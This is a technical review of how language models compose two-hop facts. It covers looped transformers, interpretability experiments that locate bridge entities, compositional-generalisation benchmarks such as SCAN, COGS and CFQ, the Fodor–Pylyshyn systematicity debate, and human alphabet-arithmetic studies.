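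In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka argues that looping has attracted too much excitement and treats it as one way to get the effect of a larger model. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly described model, runs its 22 layers twice, which amounts to 44 layers without the extra parameters. Raschka's view is right about the amount of computation, but Kohli and colleagues showed that reused layers can compose facts where the same number of separate layers cannot.

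Greater general ability is the explanation closest to Pachocki's. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, including a 25-point gain on difficult science questions. But the gains were uneven. Among the largest were those on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where the score rose from 28% to 92%, and on a causal reasoning test, where it rose from 44% to 100%. On multiple-choice school exam questions, it rose only from 81% to 89%. Better pretraining could produce this pattern, but so could a design that helps mainly with tasks that take several dependent steps.

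Subramani objects that "more intelligent" does not explain how a model carries out more retrievals before its first word. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a gap on long chains of arithmetic that also needs a more specific explanation. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Part of this lead came from statistically guessing the final result, but with operations that make guessing harder, Astra's lead over the other models was still about threefold. If Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, extra depth alone cannot account for the whole difference, and Astra must also use its layers more effectively. Looping and better training could each have that effect.

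When Subramani saw Astra's early scores on mathematics, he first suspected contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. He largely dropped this suspicion after Astra did well on questions he had just made up. OpenAI may still have trained Astra on many other multi-hop questions, which would give it practice at composing even if it had not memorised the answers to his questions. Such practice can help substantially. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on composite questions with reinforcement learning, failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the stability of the model's atomic knowledge changed by only 1 to 3 points. The benefit carried over only weakly to chain lengths not included in the training.

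To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one respect, such as Astra with and without its reported loops. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

### The missing training data

Each of these tests was designed to exclude stored answers without access to the model's training text. Yang and colleagues searched public text collections instead and checked some results with Google searches of the web. They acknowledge that a company could have trained its model on artificial text generated from a database of facts, which no search would find. Newly invented questions avoid stored answers to the whole question, but a model may still have stored the answer to several of its steps combined. For example, a travel guide could state which capital lies farthest down the Danube, and a model that had memorised this would need fewer steps than the question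 suggests.

Because the training data are undisclosed, researchers also cannot sort questions into ID and OOD tests, so correct and wrong answers are equally ambiguous. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro correctly goes from an age of 86 to the element with that atomic number, the step from 86 to the element may have been a second hop in thousands of training sentences or in none. Only if it appeared in none would the answer suggest a general ability to reuse any fact.

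OLMo 7B is an exception because its developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues tested 557 versions of it saved during pretraining. They found 110 composite questions for which the model could recall both atomic facts at some point and showed no sign of guessing. In each of these questions, the first entity and the answer never occurred in the same training sequence. OLMo answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and for 12 of those it had learned both atomic facts first.

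## What happens inside a language model between the two steps

A correct answer does not show whether a model found the bridge entity along the way, so researchers have also looked for the bridge inside pretrained models. Some of their evidence is correlational and comes from reading the bridge from the model's hidden states while it processes a two-hop question. The rest comes from interventions, in which they change a hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

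### Recalling the bridge and using it

In the earlier of their two 2024 studies, Yang and colleagues measured each hop separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, one of which asks for the mother of a song's singer.

To test the first hop, researchers measured how highly the first token of "Stevie Wonder" scored at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and measured the score again. If the model works out who the singer is, the token should score higher with the original wording.

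For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

Here p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one set of probabilities is a poor match for the other. Yang and colleagues shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased Stevie Wonder's score and checked whether consistency rose. This intervention works even when the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is.

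The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where the most prompts passed. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models recalled the bridge more often but were no better at using it. Both hops succeeded in at most 46% of prompts for the 7B model, where chance is 25%. Results varied widely by question type. In the 70B model, both hops succeeded in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. A rate of 64% is what we would expect if each hop succeeded 80% of the time.

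Part of the difference between the hops may come from the tests. The nudge changes one layer at a time, pushing the hidden state towards the form in which the output layer recognises "Stevie". Shi's editing experiments suggest that the second hop needs the bridge in another form, so the nudge may miss a second hop that works. The first-hop score, on the other hand, can overstate the first hop. In the 7B model's comparison with another song, it peaked at the last layer, where it measures only how likely the model is to write "Stevie" next and where it is too late for another lookup. In the comparison with another relation, it peaked at layer 20 of 32, early enough for another lookup.

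### Feeding a later state back into an earlier layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models to find out at which layers the two hops take place. They used questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model still answered correctly when the prompt left out the song or the word "performer". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

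A method called Patchscopes reads a hidden state by copying it into a second prompt, which lists several entities with a short description of each, and letting the model continue the list. If the model writes "John Lennon", the hidden state encoded him. Patchscopes recovered the bridge from the last token of the song's title in 41 to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly.

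The table shows the average layer at which the bridge and the answer first became readable for questions the models got right. The last column covers the questions they got wrong.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable | Answer first readable | Wrong answers that feeding back could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
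| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% |

The order matches the two-copy route that Wang and colleagues found in small networks, where the bridge is in the lower layers and the answer is in higher ones. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model answered wrongly.

These readings are correlational, so Biran and colleagues added an intervention called back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, then reran the question with that state inserted at an earlier layer in the same position. This gives the model a second pass through the early layers, which hold the facts it uses for first hops. If the model had failed because its later layers lacked the second fact, the extra pass should help. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model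 and the token changed. Looped transformers build a similar second pass into the architecture.

The percentages count a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues present the result as a sign of what the later layers lack, and say it is not yet a practical method because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

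Liu and colleagues found that the final answer often became readable at the last token of the question no later than the bridge did at the first entity. A model that always finished one hop before starting the next would not produce this pattern. Their evidence comes from reading hidden states, so it cannot show which of the readable entities the model used.

### Two routes to Austin

Such early answers may occur because a model has more than one route to them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

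Researchers built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features, which are internal units that often stand for a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raised the model's score for "Austin".

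This trace describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model then gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. The researchers also traced a matching prompt about Oakland and activated its California features in place of the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

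The trace also contained direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. The model was therefore deriving "Austin" and reaching it by direct association at the same time. The association may be looser than a stored composite. Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, so the name Dallas could raise Austin's score whatever the question. The swap to California was strong enough to override this association.

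If a model can answer the same question by two routes, it may both derive the composite and store it. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and someone edited that fact in the model. The route through Texas could then lead to Houston while the direct connection still favoured Austin, and the answer would depend on which was stronger. A model that gives an outdated answer after an edit may therefore still have a working two-step route.

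Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case therefore shows that both routes can coexist, but not how often they do.

### When a model goes straight to the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) made a broader comparison in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, testing 18 two-step tasks, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and outputs, such as book titles followed by their authors' birth years, and then a new input. The prompts did not name the relations, because wording such as "the birth year of the author of" might push the model towards working in steps. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues had used such wording.

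Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result with the logit lens, using only questions for which the model knew both steps and got the final answer right. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite was clearly readable on the way. For example, "bogus" led to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The director never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. The signs of an intermediate result differed even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling the result or adding 100 and doubling it.

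Of the individual questions, 82% fell clearly on one side, with the intermediate result either ranking among the top two words at some layer or never rising above about tenth place.

The best predictor of which happened was whether one fixed shift could turn inputs into answers. In the terms used for TransE, this means giving the composite relation a vector of its own:

x(film) + w ≈ x(director's birth year)

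Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted w on 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better the fit, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result. Fit accounted for 65% of the variation in this trace between tasks in the 3B model (r² = 0.65), and figures for other models were similar. With a second method of reading hidden states, the figure fell to 30%, so the measured strength of the relationship depends on the method.

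A model that goes straight to the answer need not be looking it up in a list, because the same shift applies to every film and could work for films whose directors' birth years the model has never seen stated. The film title's embedding may already contain much of the answer, as in the embedding solution Ravfogel and colleagues constructed. For birth years, the shift may also achieve less than it seems to, because Khandelwal and Pavlick represent each answer by its first token. For a year, that is probably only the first few digits, and a film's era already suggests the decade in which its director was born.

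They also took a hidden state from the task of giving a word's opposite in German and inserted it into the Spanish task, where the model was working on a different word. The model's predictions moved towards the Spanish word for the first word's opposite, so the inserted state contained that opposite and the model used it. The effect was largest for these translation tasks and smaller for tasks about products and companies. It was also smaller for questions in which the intermediate result had not been readable, as one would expect if the model was skipping it.

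Across tasks, the readability of the intermediate result was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate result was also readable on many questions that the model got wrong.

### The limits of linear composition

The shift is a linear relation, in which the same formula applies to every entity. A model could chain two such relations by applying one formula after the other, as TransE does. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that formulas of this kind closely approximate how language models retrieve some relations.

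In the cognitive-science paper *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025) examine why such composition generalises only in part. They identify two causes. Combinations that a model retrieves accurately generalise better than those it is unsure of or gets wrong. Combinations also generalise better when the entities in the combined facts are more similar in meaning. A relation that worked as one fixed formula would not depend on which entities it joined. They compare this dependence on entities with how people interpret adjectives, whose effect also varies with the word they modify.

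The result suggests that linear composition is least reliable for facts a model has learned poorly. It does not show that the model uses stored composites instead in those cases, because a model can also derive an answer through nonlinear steps.

### Swapping the unspoken word

Newer models show stronger evidence of derivation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. For each word, this tool finds the direction in a hidden state that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later in the text. Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for changes between layers, so it gives meaningful readings earlier in the network.

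On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction without changing the rest of the hidden state, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, with randomly chosen replacements of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

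Swapping the "spider" direction could change the answer directly if that direction contains some of "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate word before it has computed the answer.

Another experiment exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts asking for the capital, the main language or the continent, and the same swap changed the answer to all three. This matters for composition because a bridge is most useful if any second relation can be applied to it. Across 16 relations applied to countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

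*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at the company's request, considers a rival explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might link champagne with a general idea of Frenchness, separately register that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two to get Paris, without ever looking up the capital of France as a second step. The reviewer thinks this unlikely, because swapping the country should then work no better than swapping the answer at the same layers, and in Anthropic's tests it worked much better. But when the reviewer repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. The rival explanation, which resembles the fixed shift that Khandelwal and Pavlick found, remains possible for those prompts.

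The clearest case of step-by-step order is arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answers 49. Under the lens, 21 reached the top rank first, then 42 and finally 49, and interventions confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared. This is one short calculation, but its order is what hop-by-hop computation would produce, unlike the early answers that Liu and colleagues found.

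### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A model can represent a bridge even when the question doesn't require it. The review describes how models recall many facts about an entity as soon as they read its name. After "Michael Jordan", for instance, a model represents both basketball and Chicago before it reads what is being asked. Similarly, reading the title "Imagine" may lead a model to represent John Lennon whether or not the answer depends on him.

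*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a representation can be readable inside a model without the model relying on it for the task at hand. The researchers gave a model short passages in languages such as Spanish, and the representation of "Spanish" was equally readable whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model named a different author if asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, but if asked to continue the passage, it still did so in Spanish.

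A model can also keep track of something that a lens does not show. When the model had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the line in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of the length. Yet the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it. Likewise, a bridge that a lens cannot find may be present in another form. The probes that Johnston and colleagues trained hardly found a bridge even in networks that seemed to compose.

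Even when a trained probe for the unspoken word succeeds, most of what it detects may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. The Anthropic researchers built such probes for 90 two-hop prompts and split each probe into two parts. The part that the Jacobian lens could express made up only about 10 to 15% of the probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the smaller part.

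Researchers now use these readings to judge whether models explain themselves truthfully, so the choice of tool matters. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning on two-hop questions with what its hidden states contain. It counts the model as having used the bridge if a linear probe or the tuned lens detects it at either of two positions in the question. The Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, tends to skip the intermediate word and show the answer. If both tools miss a bridge that the model used, a truthful explanation that names the bridge will look false.

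## Benchmarks of compositional generalisation

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks, or connectionist models, as a theory of the mind. Their argument centred on whether a learner combines known parts or stores each combination whole. Machine-learning researchers later developed a family of tests based on this argument.

### The argument from systematicity

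In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know one sentence without the other. Vocabulary is not systematic in this way, since a person can know the word "cat" and have no idea what a deciduous conifer is. The natural explanation for the systematicity of sentences is that speakers build both sentences from the same words by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to thought, and conclude that the mental representations of John loving the girl and the girl loving John must be made of the same parts.

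They argue that a network need not represent the thoughts this way. It might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", with no special connection between them, so it could have one and lack the other. The ordinary transformers in the two-hop experiments have a gap of this kind when they can use a fact as a first hop but not as a second.

The systematicity argument concerns explanation more than behaviour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list is probably the most efficient way to implement it, and a mind with the list would pass every test. But the list doesn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a system of symbols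 and rules. In that case, they say, the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only describe how the brain carries it out.

### The connectionist reply

The best reply is that networks can have structured representations without being collections of symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, note that connectionists had already made many attempts to build them. Paul Smolensky proposed giving each participant a vector and each role another vector, and multiplying the two:

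John loves the girl = John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved
the girl loves John = girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a table of each number in one vector multiplied by each number in the other. The same vector for John appears in both lines, so a network that can form the first can form the second. If the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the sum by the vector for "lover" gives exactly the vector for whoever does the loving.

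Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar can allow "John" before "loves" but never after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but point out that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas a network needs extra design to become systematic. Smolensky agreed that designing such a network takes ingenuity. The disagreement is then about what counts as an explanation. It was still open in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* listed half a dozen networks offered as answers and found it unclear whether they were.

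### SCAN

A benchmark of compositional generalisation includes some combinations of known parts in the training data and keeps others for the test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and such a split can measure only the behaviour. A low score therefore counts against a claim that a network composes, but a high score does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain systematicity.

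Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, an older type that reads one word at a time, and trained each design five times. The table gives the average for the best design on each split.

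| Split | Commands kept for the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command containing "turn left", which training shows only on its own | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command containing "jump", which training shows only on its own | 1.2% |

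On the random split, one network design still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But most of the pieces of each test command had appeared in training, so the network mainly had to recombine them.

In both the "jump" and "turn left" splits, the network is trained on one command by itself and on other commands combined with "twice", "after" and so on. In the "turn left" split, the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left and jump left", so the network is trained to produce it in the middle of longer sequences. In the "jump" split, JUMP occurs only as the complete answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni suggest that the extra training on LTURN explains the gap between the two splits. Venuto and Venuto's transformers likewise benefited from seeing a fact in the right position.

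The network's internal states fit this account. The state for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that for "look", but the closest match for "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had no evidence that jumping was the same kind of action as running, so it did not apply "twice" to it.

Lake and Baroni then added composed "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would need none of these examples. The network's good "turn left" score didn't come from a clean rule either. In a typical run, all 45 of its errors were on longer commands in which "turn left" or "turn left thrice" was one half. It could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

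SCAN is also a narrow test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that very simple models can do well on it without generalising compositionally, and proposes a harder variant.

### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. A network reads a sentence and writes out its meaning as a logical formula:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

The number after each x is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

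Eighteen of the 21 are lexical, meaning that the test puts a known word into a known sentence structure where it did not appear in training. The other three are structural. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), while in the test they modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Clauses and phrases are nested at most two deep in training and 3 to 12 deep in the test.

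Kim and Linzen's transformers scored at least 96% on new sentences like those in training, but 35% on sentences that tested gaps in the training data. Two kinds of recurrent network scored 32% and 16% on the gaps. Scores on this test also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. Accuracy was lowest on structural gaps, at or near zero.

Part of the benchmark's difficulty comes from how it represents meanings as formulas. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of these formulas strongly affect scores. A network might therefore interpret a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong because of how it numbers the variables.

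### CFQ

SCAN and COGS rely on their designers to choose which combinations to hold out. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to measure how new the combinations in a test are. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a query that finds the answer in the Freebase database. A program generated the questions and queries from a list of rules, so the rules behind each question are known. Keysers and colleagues call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds.

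In their illustration, the training set has "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test then asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every part is familiar, but the parts have new partners. To measure this over a whole dataset, they calculate

D = 1 − Σ pᵏ^α · qᵏ^(1−α)

where pᵏ is the share of training made up by item k and qᵏ is its share of the test. D is 0 if the two sets have the same mixture and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5. For compounds they use 0.1, which makes it matter mainly whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose a compound makes up 10% of the test and 1% of training. It could contribute at most 0.1 to the sum. With α = 0.1 it contributes 0.079, close to the maximum, but with α = 0.5 only 0.032.

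An algorithm then assigns questions to training or test so that D is as large as possible for compounds, about 0.7, while staying at or below 0.02 for atoms. Three kinds of network scored over 97% on a random split but only 15 to 19% on these splits, despite having about 96,000 training questions. Accuracy fell as the compounds in training and test became more different, and this difference accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in scores, compared with 11 to 22% for differences in length.

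### How newer models do

Pretrained language models have made much of this look easier. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the benchmarks with ordinary fine-tuning, and with reinforcement learning after a round of fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce each correct answer word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those that score better. The table shows the percentage correct, using the better of two scoring rules for reinforcement learning.

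| Test | Best score when introduced | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 21 | 12 | 23 | 18 | 23 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90 | 69 | 72 | 78 | 79 |
| COGS | 35 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| CFQ, most divergent splits | 19 | 81 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

The large gains are on COGS and CFQ, which use English sentences, and CFQ's answers are in a common query language. These models had probably been trained on most of the required structures many times before they were given the benchmark. They had no such prior exposure to SCAN's invented action sequences, and on its length split, models with billions of parameters still score about the same as small recurrent networks did in 2017. The "turn left" scores are lower than the original score, but the original was the best of 180 designs, and Lake and Baroni had repeated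 the bare command until it made up a tenth of training.

Fu and Liu found that when fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was common in training. Reinforcement learning made this error less common, but when models were allowed several attempts at each question, the two kinds of training did about equally well. So the fine-tuned model could often produce the right answer but ranked a familiar one above it.

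Both models date from 2024 and are small, so today's strongest models would probably do better. Specialised methods reached near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS some time ago, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), they needed either extra generated training data or drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond the benchmarks.

### Training on many small languages

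Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer, with 1.4 million parameters, but changed how it was trained. Each of the 100,000 training episodes used a new invented language with its own randomly generated rules. The network read up to 14 examples, such as "dax" for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, and then had to translate new phrases. Memorising one language doesn't help with the next, so the loss favours a general way of working out meanings from examples and combining them. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network learns how to learn a language.

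Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, with 14 examples to study and 10 phrases to translate. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled in proportion to their probability, and 100% of the time when it gave its most likely answer. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as translating every word as one circle. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training at about the rate people make them.

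For SCAN, each episode reshuffled the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean WALK. The error rate on the "jump" split fell from 99.27% for the same transformer with ordinary training to 0.22%. On the lexical gaps in COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. The network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and the structural gaps in COGS.

Critics reply that the network learned the range of its training episodes. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that, ignoring which word had which meaning, 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni used for validation had a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. This overlap does not affect the language used in the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded every language with the same structure from training.

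Goodale and Mascarenhas did find failures in that language, testing a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples the same and generated 100 new phrases to translate. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some and 25 under none. It translated one phrase correctly 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%, but the accuracy of a learner that had the rule would not depend on colour or order.

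The clearest case is repetition. Every training rule produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word meaning "repeat three times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or one that left its input unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, the networks could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though their training included rules of lengths three and five. They expect people would learn it easily, but did not test this.

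Lake and Baroni largely accept the limit, concluding that their method works when a new language resembles the training languages, even if the particular phrases are new, and fails when the language is of a new kind. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) suggests that the same may hold for people, whose ability to combine parts could come from a learning procedure shaped by earlier experience. On that view, the network's failures are evidence that its experience is narrower than people's, not that it lacks an innate ability. Separating these possibilities would require testing people on rules outside their own experience, which is hard to do with adults.

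Dziri and colleagues raised a related objection to language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using problems such as multiplying long numbers. They argued that a model can get a calculation right by matching its pieces to patterns from training, without having a procedure that works for numbers of any length. The SCAN networks similarly succeeded on random splits, where most of the pieces were already familiar.

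### More data, or more varied data

The evidence suggests that whether a larger training set is enough depends on what the additional data contain. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, giving 100 examples of each key word instead of one improved the lexical cases for all three model designs, while a transformer five times the size did no better. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more data continued to help, but compositional generalisation remained hard at every training size.

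*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separates the effect of more data from that of more varied data, using images that combine two properties, such as shape and colour. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell by 27 to 95%. Adding images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but adding new combinations or more possible values for each property did. This agrees with the two-hop experiments of Wang and colleagues, where raising the ratio of composites to facts made a difference but adding facts at a fixed ratio did not.

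A good representation can greatly reduce the number of combinations a network must see in training. Suppose the network represents each image as the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. With 10 shapes and 10 colours there are 100 combinations but only 20 vectors, and 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out the other 81.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives the limits of sums for kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how to weight similarities to the training examples. Even when the representation is divided into parts, such a model can only add up values for the combinations of parts that appeared in training. Some tasks cannot be solved this way, including one close to relational composition.

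Suppose a model learns which pairs of people belong to the same family. It knows that Ana is related to Bea and Bea to Cal, and that Dina is related to Eva and Eva to Finn, and has to judge pairs it has never seen. For a new pair, it can only add a score for the first person, f, to one for the second, g. The answer is yes for Ana with Cal and for Dina with Finn, so those two sums should be high. It is no for Ana with Finn and for Dina with Cal, so those should be low. But the two high sums and the two low sums have the same total:

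f(Ana) + g(Cal) + f(Dina) + g(Finn)

So no choice of scores works. The model would have to represent Ana and Cal by the family they share, but a kernel model's representation is fixed. Deeper networks can learn such a representation, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### What these tests share with two-hop questions

A two-hop ID test resembles the random split of SCAN, and an OOD test resembles the "jump" split, where training shows a part only on its own. In both SCAN and two-hop tests, a network trained in the ordinary way often cannot use such a part in a combination, but training on similar combinations of that part helps.

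The tasks make different demands, however. In CFQ, Keysers and colleagues replace names with placeholders, so a question becomes "Did M0's spouse produce M1?" The network only has to write a query, and the spouse is looked up in the database, so the network never needs to recall the bridge entity. SCAN has 13 words, each seen thousands of times in training, and the difficulty lies in the rules for combining them. The random graphs of Wang and colleagues have in effect one rule, "look up, then look up again", and 40,000 facts that must be available for either lookup.

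The steps also depend on each other differently. To translate "jump twice and walk", a network can look up "jump" and "walk" independently, and it writes one action at a time, with each action available as input for the next. When a network answers a two-hop question at once, the second lookup depends on the first, and the network can't write out the intermediate result. It could therefore handle new sentences well and still fail to answer where Ana's mother was born.

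Lake and Baroni's meta-learned network is even further from the two-hop case, because its examples are in the prompt and its parameters do not change during a test. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network that learned over many tasks to combine rules from examples in its input. Neither experiment tests whether a network can combine what it has stored in its parameters. The difference matters, since the released language models in *ImplicitHop* did far better on chains of facts in the prompt than on chains they had to recall.

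## How people learn composites

The relation "two letters later" is a composite because it applies "next letter" twice. Anyone who knows the alphabet can count to the letter two places after A, even if nobody has asked them before. Psychologists use such questions to find out whether people keep working out the answer after long practice or come to memorise it.

### Counting through the alphabet

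In alphabet arithmetic, people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners say they count one letter at a time, which is consistent with their response times. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, reports that they take about one second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter counted.

In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (1991), Logan and Klapp trained eight people on ten letters, either A to J or K to T, with the numbers 2 to 5. Over 12 sessions, the time that each extra letter added fell from 486 to 45 ms. Reciting the alphabet took 115 ms per letter, so they concluded that people were no longer counting.

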